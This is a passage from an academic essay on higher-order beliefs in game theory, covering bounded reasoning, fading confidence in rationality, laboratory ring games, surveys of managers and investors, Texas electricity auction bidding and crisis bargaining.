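This result holds only in some models, so a researcher has to find out whether the situation she is studying fits one of them. If she has established only the first m orders of belief, she can't distinguish Heifetz and Kets's players from players who have common belief in infinite depth, to whom the structure theorem still applies. She has to find the order at which players expect reasoning to stop, and the imagined player at that order has to be nearly sure that its rival is limited. If it gave a limited rival only a 1 per cent chance, remote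 doubts about an unlimited rival could still determine what it does.

### When trust in rationality runs out

In *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020) study what happens when players suspect each other of being irrational. Players can form beliefs at every order, but they may be more or less confident, at each order, that others have followed the reasoning so far.

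Apart from a change of units, their main example is the email version of the investment game in which each message has an even chance of being lost. A firm that knows the state is good then thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is one step behind it in the exchange of messages. It waits if it thinks the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to wait.

Suppose each firm is 90 per cent confident that its rival is rational, however many messages the rival has received, and that an irrational rival might do anything. If a rational rival one step behind would wait, the chance that the rival waits is at least 0.9 × ⅔ = 60 per cent, so the firm waits. The same calculation applies at every later step, so nobody invests. Constant doubt about rationality therefore makes no difference here, provided each firm stays more than 60 per cent confident that its rival is rational.

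If confidence falls by a tenth with each order, to 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59 per cent, then at the fifth step the firm can be sure only of a 39 per cent chance that its rival will wait, which is no longer enough to rule out investing. A firm with five or more orders of knowledge that the state is good can then reasonably invest or wait, just as it could under common knowledge.

Germano and colleagues prove two general results. If confidence stays above a threshold close enough to 1 at every order, remote doubts about payoffs can still single out any action that is a strict best response to some reasonable belief. If confidence fades to zero, however slowly, remote doubts can no longer do this, and refinements can again be robust.

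The two papers relax different assumptions, and they disagree less than their titles suggest. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016) distinguish a limit on a player's ability to think about what others think from a limit on its willingness to believe that others are rational. Heifetz and Kets limit ability, while Germano and colleagues limit confidence in others' rationality and find that predictions can become robust even if it is common belief that everyone can reason without end. They also show that a small doubt isn't enough to make predictions robust if it stays the same size at every order. A firm that is 95 per cent sure of its rival's rationality, and equally sure at each further order, may be as sensitive to very high-order beliefs as a perfect reasoner.

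Fading confidence seems the more realistic case. A manager who is fairly sure that a rival is competent has less reason to be sure what the rival thinks of her competence, and even less at the next order. If confidence fades, it also matters less why people stop reasoning. Germano and colleagues' result also covers a player who could think further but expects others to behave without reasoning beyond some point, because that player has lost confidence in their rationality at that point.

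### When are two belief hierarchies close?

A second objection to Weinstein and Yildiz's results concerns how they measure closeness between belief hierarchies, rather than how well people reason. They count two hierarchies as close if they nearly agree at every order up to some high one, however much they differ above it. Germano and colleagues define a distance of this kind by multiplying the difference at each order n, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 1/2ⁿ and adding up the results. Two hierarchies that agree on the first ten orders and differ completely on all the others are only 1/1,024 apart.

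A stricter measure takes the largest difference at any order, which puts the same two hierarchies at the maximum distance of 1. Germano and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Chen and others that strategic behaviour converges if hierarchies converge by a strict standard of this kind. In the structure theorem's retail example, the types are sure at some remote order that there is a subsidy. By such a standard, they are not close to types who take it as common knowledge that there is none.

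A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In the email game with a 1 per cent chance of losing each message, the good state never becomes common p-belief for any p of 50 per cent or more, even after a thousand messages, because each firm still thinks its rival probably didn't receive its last message.

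In the version with a single message and no replies, the good state is common p-belief at 99 per cent once the message arrives. Investing requires only 60 per cent confidence, which is why it survived in that version.

Which standard to use depends on what the researcher can find out. Interviews with managers could reveal at most a few orders of belief, so she would have no grounds for ruling out a large difference at higher orders. If she knows that both firms attended the same announcement, she has a reason to think their beliefs nearly agree at every order, and she would be disregarding that information if she used the permissive standard.

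Heifetz and Kets also have to choose which players count as close. They never count a player of depth 4 as close to one of depth 5, even if the two share their first four orders of belief. A researcher must therefore be able to tell a manager who has no fifth-order belief from one who has such a belief but has never put it into words. If she can't, she can't rule out that an unspoken belief determines what the manager does, and the argument for robustness loses its premise.

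The equilibrium prediction for the four-firm market is still sensitive under the stricter standard. When demand was 1, the firm that shut down differed from a firm with common knowledge only in a tenth-order belief that demand was 1.02. Their beliefs therefore differed by at most 0.02 at any order, which is close even by this standard, yet the firm with common knowledge made 0.2 units and the other made none. A smaller difference could have the same effect through a longer chain of beliefs.

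Fading confidence does limit the sensitivity in that market. Suppose a firm thinks each rival has a 90 per cent chance of following the chain of reasoning, expects that rival to give its own rivals only an 81 per cent chance, and so on, and expects anyone who doesn't follow the chain to produce the equilibrium output. An error of 0.01 at the far end of the chain then changes the firm's output by at most 0.018, and by 0.003 when the error is nine steps away.

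## Do firms and people reason about what others believe?

If confidence in other people's reasoning fades from one order of belief to the next, very high orders matter little. How fast it fades, and whether people reason about each other's beliefs at all, are empirical questions. The evidence is hard to interpret because a manager's beliefs may not determine her actions. She may have a clear opinion about what her rivals expect but ignore it when she sets her price. Or she may charge exactly what a long chain of beliefs would justify, but only because she copied last year's price.

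### Counting orders in the laboratory

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) used ring games to measure how far people reason, where each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player in the ring.

In a simplified version of the method, four firms each choose format A or format B. Firm 1 earns 10 if it matches firm 2 and nothing otherwise. Firm 2 has the same incentive to match firm 3, and firm 3 to match firm 4. Firm 4's profit depends partly on firm 1's choice, which closes the ring, but firm 4 always earns more with A. A second game is identical except that firm 4 always earns more with B.

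A rational firm 4 switches from A in the first game to B in the second. Firm 3's payoffs are the same in both games, so it has a reason to switch only if it thinks firm 4 is rational. Firm 2 has a reason to switch only if it thinks that firm 3 is rational and that firm 3 thinks firm 4 is rational. Firm 1 needs one more level of such beliefs. When a person plays all four positions in both games, the positions in which she switches show how many levels she reasons through.

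The method assumes that people who do not reason to a given order ignore payoff changes that matter only at that order. Kneeland describes this assumption as considerably weaker than those of other designs. Researchers using the method also don't have to guess what a level-0 player does.

| Position | What a correct switch requires | Participants who met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 4 | Being rational | 93% |
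| Firm 3 | Also believing that others are rational | 71% |
| Firm 2 | Also believing that others believe this | 44% |
| Firm 1 | One further order of the same belief | 22% |

The largest group, 27 per cent, believed that others were rational and went no further. The games do not show how much further the top 22 per cent would have reasoned. As a robustness check, Kneeland also ran a second treatment in which the games came in random order.

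People who stopped early may have been unable to go further, or they may have doubted that anyone else would, and we can't tell which from their choices. In the simplified game, such doubts would have been too pessimistic. A randomly chosen participant in firm 2's position had a 44 per cent chance of switching correctly. If the rest chose the same format in both games, and half of them chose A, then firm 2 would choose A in the first game 72 per cent of the time. Firm 1 should therefore choose A in the first game and, by the same calculation, B in the second. Anyone who knew how the other participants behaved would have switched in every position, yet only 22 per cent of people did.

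The orders in the table are beliefs about rationality. Every participant could see everyone's payoffs, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of doubts about payoffs. Those doubts produce the results in the email game and the four-firm market.

Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that a game's structure can also change the order of rationality a person appears to have, enough to invalidate the measurement. They therefore designed a new class of ring games and compared individuals across games. Structure can matter because a person may work out her best response but avoid it if it pays nothing when she is wrong about the next player. A researcher would then mistake her caution for shallow reasoning.

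### Acting against one's own stated beliefs

Researchers infer beliefs from choices in ring games, which works only if people act on what they believe. In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Yun Wang (2015) checked this by asking players what they thought their opponents would do and what they thought their opponents believed.

In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. Suppose the first player can end it on her first turn and get 4, leaving 1 for the other. If she passes, the second player can take 8 and leave 2. If he passes too, she can take 16 and leave 4. If she passes again, he can take 32 and leave 8 on the last turn. If nobody ends the game, she gets 64 and he gets 16.

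At the last turn, the second player does better taking 32 than passing and getting 16. The first player can foresee this, so she should take 16 the turn before instead of waiting for 8. The same reasoning applies at each earlier turn, so the first player should end the game immediately. Like the induction in the email game, this reasoning requires more levels of beliefs about beliefs in longer games.

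Passing can still be sensible. The first player gets 2 by passing if the second player ends the game at his first turn, but she can get at least 16 if he doesn't. She should therefore pass unless she is more than 86 per cent sure that he will end it then. An observer who sees only that she passed can't tell whether she failed to reason ahead or reasoned well about a generous opponent.

Wang's questions help to separate these explanations. In the standard game, where both players can gain if they keep passing, participants chose the most profitable action given their stated beliefs less often than in a version where the payoffs always added to the same total. They were also less likely to believe that their opponents would maximise their own earnings, or that their opponents expected them to do the same.

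So the possibility of a joint gain affected both what people believed and how closely they followed their beliefs. Players may have cared about the other person's earnings, or may have stated beliefs they had not thought about until asked. Either way, a researcher who inferred beliefs from passing alone would have got some of them wrong.

### What managers think other managers expect

Surveys can measure beliefs without inferring them from behaviour. In *Do You Know That I Know That You Know…?*, Kumar, Coibion and colleagues (2021) asked managers of firms in New Zealand about their own expectations for the economy and their higher-order expectations, including what they thought other managers expected. The researchers also gave managers different information and observed how both sets of beliefs changed.

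The results can be used to test the noisy-signal models from earlier sections. Suppose everyone knows that inflation averages 2 per cent in the long run, and each manager sees a signal of this year's rate with a reliability v of 0.5. A manager whose signal is 6 per cent expects inflation of 4 per cent and expects the average manager to expect 3 per cent. A manager whose signal is −2 per cent expects 0 per cent and thinks the average manager expects 1 per cent. In such a model, managers think that others' expectations are closer to the long-run average than their own, and the size of the gap can be used to work out how noisy the signals are.

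Kumar and colleagues used the survey to set the main parameters of a model of this kind, then tested its other predictions. The basic model did not fit well. Adding level-k reasoning did not fix the problem, but letting managers start from different beliefs about the long run did.

The noisy-signal duopoly also makes the assumption that failed, that firms disagree only because they have received different signals. This assumption lets a modeller calculate a firm's third-order expectation from one parameter, v. If managers also disagree about what is normal, two of them can see the same news and still expect different things. The third-order expectation then also depends on what each manager thinks the other considers normal, so it can't be calculated from v alone.

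However, the beliefs in the survey were about the whole economy, and no single manager has much influence on inflation. A firm with one large competitor has more reason to think about what that competitor expects, and may do so more carefully.

### Buying shares on what others expect

To test whether people act on their beliefs about what others believe, a researcher has to change those beliefs without changing people's own views. In *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024) tried to do this with American retail investors.

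In November 2023, a representative sample of employed investors assigned probabilities to different stock market returns, then said what they thought other investors expected. Their own expectations and those they attributed to others had a correlation of 0.51, so many thought that others saw the market differently. Randomly chosen groups then received either data on past earnings growth, which mainly changed what investors themselves expected, or a report of other investors' forecasts, which mainly changed what they thought others expected. In February 2024, the investors reported what they owned.

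Investors who had become more optimistic held more stocks, while those who had come to think that others were more optimistic held fewer. With investors' own expectations held constant, a 10 per cent rise in the expectation they attributed to others lowered the share of their portfolio in stocks by 14.2 percentage points. Without that control, the estimated fall was 5.8 points.

The two estimates differ because the beliefs tend to rise together and have opposite effects. The Cournot duopoly has the same pattern. A firm's output is half its own expectation of demand, minus a quarter of what it expects its rival to expect, plus smaller terms. Suppose these two expectations varied by the same amount across firms and had a correlation of 0.51, while expectations beyond the second order stayed fixed. A researcher who compared output with the second-order expectation alone would estimate an effect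 of −0.25 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.005. She would conclude that beliefs about rivals' beliefs hardly matter, although their true effect is half as large as the effect of the firm's own expectation.

Investors have a different reason from Cournot firms to react this way. In Gorodnichenko and Yin's model, an investor who thinks she is faster than others buys when she learns they are optimistic, because she expects to buy before their optimism raises the price. A slow investor infers new information from a price that faster investors have already moved. The more optimistic she thought they were, the less favorable the information she infers from any given price, so she buys less. The negative effect was indeed larger among people who thought they reacted slowly to financial news, though these groups were small and the estimates are imprecise.

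Using more than 20 years of surveys begun by the economist Robert Shiller, Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan (2025) find in *Speculating on Higher-Order Beliefs* that investors' beliefs about other investors give them substantial reasons to trade against their own valuation of the market. For instance, someone who thinks shares are overpriced may still buy them if she expects others to stay enthusiastic for a few more months. The surveys cover a much longer period than the experiment, but they show a motive for trading, while the experiment measured a change in the holdings people reported. Both studies concern second-order beliefs, and neither shows whether investors think about what others believe about them.

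### Firms that do not know their rivals' prices

Knowing what rivals are doing would help a firm reason about what they believe. Kim (2025), in *The Value of Competitor Information*, ran a field experiment with 3,218 American businesses that offer manicures. The review site Yelp sent canvassers to all of them, and a randomly chosen group also learned how their prices compared with those of their nine nearest competitors.

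In the 2020 draft, Kim reports that more than 46 per cent of the salons in this group could not name specific competitors or say what they charged. The information was easy to get, since the research team collected nine prices in less than nine minutes of phone calls.

Salons that received the comparison were 17 per cent more likely than the others to change their prices in the following months. They tended to move their prices closer to their nearest competitor's, whether they had been charging more or less. They also received 15 per cent more calls, page views and requests for directions through Yelp. Some of that business probably came from nearby salons, so the gain to the industry may have been smaller.

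Managers seem to have thought they already knew the market. In a follow-up experiment, Kim offered salons from the control group free information about competitors. Managers were more likely to sign up if they first had to assess how much they knew.

The experiment did not measure beliefs about beliefs. A rival's price is an action that anyone can look up, and the canvassers said nothing about what rivals knew or expected. The result is still a problem for models in which firms signal their costs through prices. A firm that charges more today to make its rival think its costs are high is wasting money if the rival never looks. Nearly half of firms in this trade can't state a competitor's price, so anyone applying a signalling model to it would need to explain which rivals see the signal.

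### What bids reveal about beliefs

Economists who study larger firms usually have data on what the firms did but not on what they believed. To interpret the data, they assume equilibrium, meaning that each firm's strategy is the best one given the strategies its rivals actually follow. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) surveys research on firms that compete over many periods. Most of this research makes the same assumption, and the survey treats models in which firms have other beliefs as an extension.

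Without that assumption, the same behaviour has several explanations. Suppose two firms each make 3.5 units in the Cournot market where the price is 12 minus total output. If they are in equilibrium, each has a unit cost of 1.5. But they could also have no costs and each wrongly expect the other to make 5. A researcher who sees only prices and quantities can't tell which explanation is right.

*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) studies electricity auctions in Texas. Companies that own power stations there plan most of their output a day ahead, then bid in an auction to raise or lower it when demand differs from the forecast. The paper uses engineering data and fuel prices to measure what each unit of power costs to produce, separately from what firms bid. It covers 99 auctions, all at 6 p.m. on weekdays between August 2002 and January 2003, when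 firms had already had a year of practice.

A bid is a schedule of how much power a firm will sell at each price. The best schedule depends on what rivals will offer. If they will offer a lot more power when the price rises, a firm can't raise the price much by holding back its own, so it should offer plenty at close to cost. If they will offer only a little more, it should hold back more.

The largest firms bid roughly in this way. Many small ones offered almost nothing beyond what they had already contracted to supply, even when they had low-cost capacity running. Except for Reliant, no firm earned more than half of what it could have gained from active bidding. Depending on the firm, the best bids would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than offering nothing extra. Low stakes therefore explain less here than they might in the disclosure experiment with duopolists,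 where people skipped a second-order step worth about a cent.

### Levels of reasoning in the Texas market

Hortaçsu and colleagues explain the differences with a cognitive hierarchy model in which a level-0 firm supplies its contracted quantity whatever the price.

In a simplified example, two firms compete, and neither has existing contracts. Each firm's marginal cost starts at $30 and rises by $1 for every 20 megawatts it sells. Small generators together offer 10 more megawatts for each dollar the price rises. If a firm expects a level-0 rival, its best bid is to offer 6.7 megawatts for every dollar by which the price exceeds $30. If it expects its rival to offer 6.7, it should offer 9.1, and if it expects 9.1, it should offer 9.8. At higher levels, the best offer approaches 10. Each step closes about three-quarters of the remaining gap, which is faster than in the Cournot duopoly.

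For 12 firms that owned 66 per cent of the state's capacity, the researchers calculated the bid a firm at each level would have made in each auction, then found the relationship between firms' characteristics and levels that best matched the real bids. Size mattered most, and the smallest of the 12 had about a 50 per cent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 per cent chance of being at level 1. The estimated effect of size was much smaller when the model also included whether a firm's traders had studied economics, business or finance. Firms barely improved during the six months.

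With only the firms' sizes as input, the model explained 67 per cent of the variation in profits, compared with 49 per cent for a model in which every firm chose its best response to its rivals' actual bids.

A nuclear plant breakdown in October and November 2002 provided a further test by removing about 2,300 megawatts from the market. The remaining plants were working on a steeper part of the industry's cost curve, so each firm had more influence on the price and should have held back more power. The three largest firms did so, offering between 19 and 31 fewer megawatts for each extra dollar of price, after allowing for changes in their own costs. The three smallest responded to changes in their own costs but did not hold back in response to the outage. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated the model without these months and then used it to predict them. It explained 56 per cent of the variation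 in profits, compared with 25 per cent for the best-response model.

The prediction for the outage is impressive, but it doesn't establish that small firms lost money because they reasoned too little about other firms' beliefs. The grid operator published the combined bids two days after each auction. Every firm except the largest would have earned more by treating the bids from three days earlier as a forecast and best responding to them. That rule requires no theory of what rivals believe, so many firms were failing at something simpler than higher-order reasoning.

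Interviews with some of the firms suggest why. The larger ones had trading floors, employees with doctorates and their own bidding software. At the smaller ones, engineers ran the bidding alongside other work and did not think about how rivals' offers affected the demand left for their own firm. A low estimated level may therefore reflect a small trading staff as much as limited reasoning ability. This fits Alaoui and Penta's idea that people weigh the effort of further thought against the stakes.

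Bids in this market reveal even less about deep reasoning. In the simplified example, a level-4 firm offers 9.94 megawatts per dollar and a level-5 firm 9.99. The researchers' calculated bids for real firms at these two levels were also very similar. A company whose traders reason through five orders would bid much the same as one whose traders reason through fifty. Where each order matters less than the one before, as in markets that satisfy Weinstein and Yildiz's exponential bound, researchers can't tell from behaviour how many orders people use.

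The levels also depend on the assumption about level 0. Hortaçsu and colleagues defend theirs by pointing out that some firms did bid the way it assumes, and that firms starting from bids at cost would have approached the best response from the opposite side, which does not match the data. Pakes (2017), discussing the work at an early stage, noted that it needed detailed assumptions nobody had tested, because there was so little earlier research.

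There was some evidence on how firms reason about their rivals, but it did not cover pricing or bidding. In a 2011 study that Hortaçsu and colleagues call pioneering, Goldfarb and Xiao applied the cognitive hierarchy model to firms' decisions about which markets to enter. When American local telephone markets opened to competition, differences between managers affected these decisions, and firms that the model classed as more sophisticated were more likely to survive.

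If the Texas estimates are right, raising the least sophisticated firms to the middle level of reasoning would improve the market's efficiency by 9 to 16 per cent, because cheap plants would run more often. Part of the gain depends on rivals knowing that these firms have improved. In the simplified example, when a level-0 firm hires a consultant and starts to bid at level 1, a rival that doesn't know this keeps offering 6.7 megawatts per dollar, while a rival that knows offers 9.1.

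For the same reason, a merger can make the market more efficient even though it leaves fewer competitors. In the simulations, this happens when a large firm takes over the bidding of a small, unsophisticated one. When a large firm merges with a medium-sized one, the loss of competition outweighs the improvement in bidding.

### Reputation in a crisis

In an international crisis, a government is more willing to stand firm if it expects the other side to give way. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, argue that a reputation for resolve therefore works partly through beliefs about beliefs. If country A starts to think that country B is more determined, A may become less determined. B can anticipate this and become more determined still.

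A survey experiment tested the argument on "quasi-elites", who stood in for the officials who make such decisions. A reputation for standing firm had a large effect on how resolved respondents thought a country would be, and higher-order beliefs accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of that effect.

A simple linear model gives a sense of how strong the feedback would have to be. Suppose B's past behaviour directly raises its resolve by one unit, and each side's resolve falls by r units for every unit it expects the other's to rise. A's resolve then falls by r, which raises B's by r², and so on. The total effect on B is

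1 + r² + r⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − r²),

and a share r² of that total comes from the feedback. A share of 40 per cent requires r to be about 0.63, and 70 per cent requires about 0.84. If people followed the feedback round only once, its share would be r²/(1 + r²), which can't exceed one-half unless r is above 1. In this model, an estimate of 70 per cent therefore means either that people reason through several rounds or that they expect each side to react by more than the change that provoked it.

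The respondents had no crisis to manage, so the experiment measures what people believe about resolve, not how they would act on those beliefs. Leaders with more at stake might think further ahead, or they might have less time to think.

Dafoe and colleagues also give a historical case in which leaders did act on such beliefs. American worries about a "missile gap" convinced Khrushchev that his bluff about Soviet missiles had worked, and he raised tensions over Berlin because he thought the Americans believed they were behind. This second-order belief was wrong. Correcting it required the Americans to act on a third-order belief, about what Khrushchev thought they believed. They leaked the truth to NATO units that they knew Soviet agents had penetrated, and Khrushchev backed down.
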